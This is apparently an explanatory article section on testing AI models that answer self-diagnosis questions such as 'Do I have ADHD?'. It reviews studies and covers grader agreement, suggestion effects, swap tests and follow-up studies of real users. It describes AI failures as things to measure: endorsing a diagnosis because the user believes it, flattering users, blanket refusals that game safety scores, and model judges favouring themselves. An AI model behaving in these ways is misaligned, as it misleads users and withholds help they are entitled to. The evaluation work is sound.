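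Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, simulated seven people with set personality traits, levels of resilience and ways of coping. Each had just learned that a relative had dementia and asked four models for advice, for 28 conversations in total. The researchers found no clear difference in how well the models calmed the simulated users. All four models wrote more than the users, on average 1.8 to 3.3 times as much, and tended to offer solutions before exploring the situation.

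In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) studied something closer to Dana's question. They used persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a trait such as flattery. To find one, they averaged the model's activity over answers that showed the trait and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. Adding the vector to the model's activity while it writes usually strengthens the trait. They studied 53 traits in two open models, and 17 of these concern how a clinician talks, including over-pathologising (reading ordinary experiences as disorders), leading questions and needless referral.

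A psychologist judged ten of these 17 traits undesirable, and neither model showed any of the ten by default. A trait counted as a default only if it scored at least 70 out of 100, though, so a model could over-pathologise fairly often and stay below that. Some of the test questions ask the model to interpret the user's experience, such as whether crying a lot after a breakup means the user is clinically depressed. But Zeng and colleagues used the question that ends "Is that social anxiety?" to measure empathy, so a warm reply that wrongly said yes could have scored well. They used a question about possible ADHD to measure how directive the model was.

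OpenAI based its October 2025 tests on detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies. For psychosis, mania and similar problems, they found 39% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In deliberately difficult conversations, an automated grader rated 92% of the updated model's replies acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests of future models.

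A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release. The mental-health part of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) covers suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately from start to finish in 60% (±14 points) without a system prompt, and in 94% (±7 points) with the prompt used in Claude's own app. The *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026), published three weeks later, describes that model's mental-health results as comparable to Opus 5's. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It has its own card, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so designers who use Fable 5.2 shouldn't rely on the figures for 5.1.

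The tests also differ in how far their graders agree:

| Test | Graders | Agreement | Do users ask about themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pombal and colleagues | One model, checked against four psychologists | Rank correlations of .16 to .42 between the model and each psychologist, and .12 to .39 between psychologists | They seek support, not a verdict |
| Badawi and colleagues | Three experts and four models | From .26 (safety) to .95 (guidance) between a model and the experts, where 1 is perfect | They seek counselling |
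| Fonseca and colleagues | Four models for the users' personality, one for the advice | .71 for a single model's personality ratings, .91 for the average of four | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | One model | Compared with a second model on three traits, none of them a clinician's | Some do |
| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 71–77% of judgements | Not the focus |

The percentages for OpenAI's clinicians make their agreement look stronger than it is, because some agreement would occur by chance. Two clinicians who each called half of the replies undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. Agreement of 74% is about halfway between that and perfect agreement.

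The ADHD test by Qin and colleagues is more direct than any of these because its raters judged the verdict itself. But it covers only one condition and does not include portraits.

### Measures for seven failures

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends splitting a broad quality into parts that a grader can pass or fail. It suggests at least 1,000 different items for simple single-reply tests and 100 for complex conversations. For questions like Dana's, seven failures need separate measures:

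| Failure | How to test for it | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited label | Describe a problem without naming a condition | Replies that name one |
| Suggestion effect | Give the same facts with opposite beliefs | The change in how often the assistant endorses the condition |
| Vague portrait | Show people their own portrait among three others | People who pick their own |
| Overconfidence | Leave out something a verdict needs, such as childhood history | Replies that give a verdict anyway, whether yes or no |
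| Unstable answer | Send the same message ten times | Pairs of replies that disagree |
| Needless refusal | Ask something the assistant should answer | Replies without a useful answer |
| Poor referral | Vary how urgently the user needs help | Missed, delayed and needless referrals |

A search for the names of conditions will find most unsolicited labels, but it will miss phrases such as "executive dysfunction", so someone has to look for those too. Finding no labels doesn't prove the rate is zero. If 3% of replies contained a label, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in 20. Some cases should run for several turns, because an assistant may give no label at first and then write "this sounds like ADHD" in its fifth reply.

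For unstable answers, suppose the assistant endorses ADHD in k of n runs. The chance that two different runs disagree is:

disagreement = 2k(n − k) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

If the assistant endorses ADHD in nine of ten runs, two of those runs picked at random will disagree 20% of the time. If it endorses ADHD in five of ten, they will disagree 56% of the time, and the answer Dana gets depends largely on luck. Low disagreement is necessary but doesn't show that the answer is right.

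Test cases for referral should include someone who is confused after a blow to the head, someone like Dana who should book an ordinary appointment, and someone who only wants a light personality sketch for a profile. Graders should also check where the assistant sends people, because Anthropic's prompt has to steer Claude away from an eating-disorder helpline that no longer exists.

Designers should test the product people actually use. Fable 5.1 scored 60% with one set of instructions and 94% with another, so designers who test without their own system prompt could badly misjudge their assistant. They should repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes, and keep some cases private so that no model learns them in training.

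### A worked example of the suggestion effect

Dana's facts can be used to write two vignettes that are identical except for one sentence. In one, Dana adds "I'm sure this is ADHD", and in the other, "I doubt this is ADHD". The designer first decides what counts as endorsing ADHD. "You probably have ADHD" should count, but "ADHD is possible, so an assessment is worthwhile" should not.

Suppose 100 such pairs give these invented results:

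| | Endorses ADHD when the user doubts it | Doesn't endorse it when the user doubts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses ADHD when the user believes it | 26 | 44 | 70 |
| Doesn't endorse it when the user believes it | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The assistant endorses ADHD in 70 cases when the user believes it and in 30 when the user doubts it, a suggestion effect of 40 percentage points. The verdict changed in 48 pairs, which statisticians call discordant. In 44 of them (b) it moved with the user's belief, and in 4 (c) it moved against it. With n pairs in total:

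effect = (b − c) ÷ n = (44 − 4) ÷ 100 = 0.40

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n = √(48 − 16) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.057

The 95% interval runs from about 29 to 51 points, which is 1.96 standard errors either way. Even at 29 points, the user's opinion would change the verdict far too often.

Four pairs moved against the user's belief, which suggests that some verdicts change at random. A few of the 44 probably changed at random too. Random changes should cancel out on average, so they don't bias the 40 points. The designer can measure how often they happen by sending the same version twice.

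A user's certainty might justify a small effect on the assistant's answer, since someone who is sure may have noticed things they haven't mentioned. But many people become sure after watching videos, and an assistant that suspects the user knows more can ask what else they have noticed.

A small suggestion effect doesn't show that the assistant's verdicts are accurate, because an assistant that told everyone they had ADHD would have an effect of zero. The designer should also compare each verdict with what clinicians think the facts support. A third version in which the user states no belief would show whether the assistant is swayed more by the user's hope or by their doubt.

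The interval holds only if the 100 cases are different. Ten stories, each repeated with ten different names, would give the designer much less information, and so would ten runs of each of ten stories. Repeated runs are still useful if the designer averages the results for each case before calculating the effect.

Suppose the designer changes the instructions and repeats the test, and five pairs change in each direction. The estimated effect is zero, with an interval of about −6 to 6 points. With 400 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about −3 to 3 points. When very few pairs change, the formula becomes unreliable and an exact method is better.

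### A worked example of the swap test

Because of the Barnum effect, asking people whether a portrait fits them won't show whether it is vague. The designer could instead run a swap test, with 40 people in ten groups of four, matched for age and type of work. The assistant would write a portrait of each person, and everyone would try to pick their own from the four in their group. If all the portraits were as general as Forer's sketch, people could only guess, and about 25% would be right.

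Suppose 18 of the 40 pick correctly, which is 45%:

standard error = √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.079

The 95% interval for the share of correct picks is about 30% to 60%. If everyone guessed, 18 or more correct picks would occur only about once in 200 such tests, so the portraits contain some specific information. They don't contain much, because if some people recognise their portrait and the rest guess, the share who recognise it is (45 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or about 27%.

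If a portrait mentions the March budget report, Dana can tell whose it is, so someone has to remove jobs, names, places and events before the test. The portraits should also be about equally long and flattering, or people may choose the nicest one.

If people can pick out their own portraits, the portraits differ in ways people recognise. They may still be untrue, because a portrait may only repeat what people already say about themselves. Designers can also ask a friend of each person to take the test. A friend's correct pick is better evidence that the portrait is true, although friends partly share the person's self-image.

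Forty people are enough to detect a large difference from guessing, but too few to compare two similar assistants. If a second assistant scored 55% with another 40 people, the ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about 22 points.

### Why always declining must not score well

An assistant that answered every message with "I can't help with that. Please see a doctor." would get perfect marks on four of the seven measures. It would never introduce a label, change its conclusion according to the user's belief, or be overconfident, and it would give the same answer every time. It would also refer everyone who needs urgent help to a doctor, though it wouldn't tell them to hurry.

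Anthropic's guidance therefore asks for tests that count both harmful replies and needless refusals. Averaging the seven measures would hide the problem, so designers should set a separate limit for each. They should also count a missing portrait as a wrong pick in the swap test. Otherwise an assistant could raise its score by describing only the people who are easy to describe.

Testers should pair each case that calls for caution with a similar one that calls for an answer. For example, they can pair "Do I have ADHD?" with "What would a clinician check before diagnosing ADHD?" They can also pair two accounts of poor concentration, one that doesn't mention childhood and one from a new parent who concentrated well until the week the baby was born. "I can't tell" is a good answer to the first account but a poor one to the second.

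Tests also need to define refusal carefully. In Anthropic's tests of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 refused none without a system prompt and 0.45% in the app, where a refusal meant declining to engage. By that definition, "Many things can affect concentration, and a professional can help" would not count as a refusal of Dana's question, even though it doesn't help Dana. A stricter test would check whether the reply says if an assessment is worthwhile, explains why, and suggests what to bring.

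### Why satisfied users don't show that it works

Users rate a reply before they can know whether it was right. Suppose 100 people hope to hear that they have ADHD, 30 of them have it, and the assistant says yes to all 100. Nearly everyone may be pleased, although the assistant was wrong about 70 of them. Sharma and colleagues found the same problem in real ratings.

Pleasant conversations can also be unhelpful in less obvious ways. One of the psychologists who reviewed the MindEval conversations complained that the AI "kept patients in their comfort zone". If an assistant did this with Dana, the conversation might never get to the short nights.

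User satisfaction is still worth recording because low ratings can show that a reply felt cold or disbelieving, and someone who feels disbelieved may ignore good advice. Designers should use ratings to improve the tone of an answer that has already passed the other tests.

### How model graders mislead

A test with thousands of replies is too large for clinicians to grade, so most developers use a model. Badawi and colleagues found that model judges often score replies too highly. On a five-point scale, all four judges rated empathy 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the experts did. GPT-4o ranked the tested models on empathy much as the experts did (.84), but agreed far less with their actual scores (.29). A grader like that can help a designer choose between two versions of an assistant, but its scores can't show whether either version is good enough.

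Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the 1,000 conversations before they calculated agreement, so even the high figures show only how well judges rank nine models, not how reliably they catch one bad reply. Agreement on safety was poor, at .26 to .69, but the experts gave every model an average safety score between 4.5 and 5, and when scores are that close, even small disagreements change the ranking.

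Models used as judges may also favour themselves. When Pombal and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, its own ranking improved in 72% of conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself slightly lower than the usual judge had. Fonseca and colleagues found no clear self-preference, but their study was too small to rule it out. In its guidance, Anthropic warns against letting a model grade itself or related models.

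Averaging several judges' ratings reduces random error but not the mistakes they share. In the test by Fonseca and colleagues, four models inferred each simulated person's traits from the conversation, and their average was highly reliable. Yet when GPT-4.1 played the users, the average fell in the correct band (low, medium or high) only 63% of the time, compared with 53% when GPT-4.1's instructions left out the personality profile. Without that comparison, the judges would have seemed much better at reading personality than they were.

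Rare failures cause a further problem, the same one that makes screening results hard to interpret. Suppose 5% of replies are overconfident, and the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 45 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 good ones. The apparent failure rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate. A designer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

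true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate) = (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

The error rates have to come from replies that clinicians have graded by hand. At least two clinicians should grade each reply, because a model can't be expected to agree with clinicians more than they agree with each other.

When an assistant is tested for the suggestion effect, the grader should see only its reply. If the grader also reads the user's message, such as "I'm sure this is ADHD", the user's certainty may influence the grade as well as the reply.

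### How simulated users mislead

Simulated users let a designer test long conversations without putting anyone at risk, but they are too easy to deal with. The psychologists who worked on MindEval noticed that the simulated patients shared information readily and accepted suggestions at once. Some were caricatures, such as a lawyer troubled by an old case who always sounded ominous. Detailed instructions made the patients' writing more human, but Pombal and colleagues checked this against psychologists playing patients, not against real patients.

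A simulated Dana would probably mention the short nights as soon as the assistant asked about sleep, then agree that they explained a lot. The real Dana might say "I sleep fine", take offence or close the app. A collaborative reply depends on the user's corrections, so a test with agreeable users will overstate how well such a reply works.

Simulated feelings are even less reliable. In Fonseca and colleagues' study, simulated users seemed less stressed after talking to the models, but the researchers warn that one model could simply be copying the calmer language of another. Differences between the users also accounted for about half of the variation in emotional change, so a test with a single simulated Dana would reveal little about other people.

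Designers can make these tests harder by telling the simulated user to reveal a fact only in reply to a specific question, to reject a correct suggestion, or to repeat a belief more firmly without adding anything. They should also compare the results with conversations that real users have agreed to share. Anthropic has offered $5 million in grants for independent tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing, partly because the right response may become clear only late in a conversation.

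### A follow-up study of real users

A simulated conversation cannot show whether a user like Dana later sees a doctor or meets the next deadline. To find out, researchers have to follow real users who have asked such a question and agreed to take part.

| Time | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before the reply | How likely the user thinks the condition is, what they want the answer for, their symptoms, sleep and distress, and whether they are already waiting for an assessment |
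| During the conversation | The model and its instructions, who first named a condition, how certain the reply was, and any referral |
| The next day | How likely the user now thinks the condition is, and what they remember the assistant saying |
| After three months | Appointments sought, changes to sleep or work, medication started or stopped, other assistants asked, and distress |
| After a year | The result of any assessment, whether the user kept the label, and any harm or delay in care |

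Asking users what they remember of a reply matters because someone who read "I lean slightly towards the lost routine" may remember "it isn't ADHD". If many users misremember the reply this way, the designer needs to change the wording, even though the reply was accurate.

Researchers should randomly assign people to different kinds of reply, because people who choose a collaborative assistant may already differ from those who prefer a short referral. Every version should be one a careful designer would be willing to release, which rules out a deliberately flattering assistant. A fair test might compare the collaborative reply with a plain explanation of the diagnostic criteria and a referral.

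A good assistant should lead more people with ADHD to an assessment without also sending people who don't have it, so more appointments wouldn't necessarily mean success. To test this, researchers need to offer a clinical assessment to a random sample of all participants, done by clinicians who don't know what the assistant said. If they looked only at people who sought an assessment themselves, they would miss those whom the assistant had wrongly reassured. The results would also show how often people who were told "you probably have ADHD" had it, which invented vignettes can't show.

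Such a study has to be fairly large. If 40% of people seek an assessment after one kind of reply and 50% after the other, researchers need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should recruit more than that, because some will drop out. People who found the assistant's reply useless may be the least likely to respond to a follow-up a year later, so researchers should ask at the start for permission to check whether an assessment took place.
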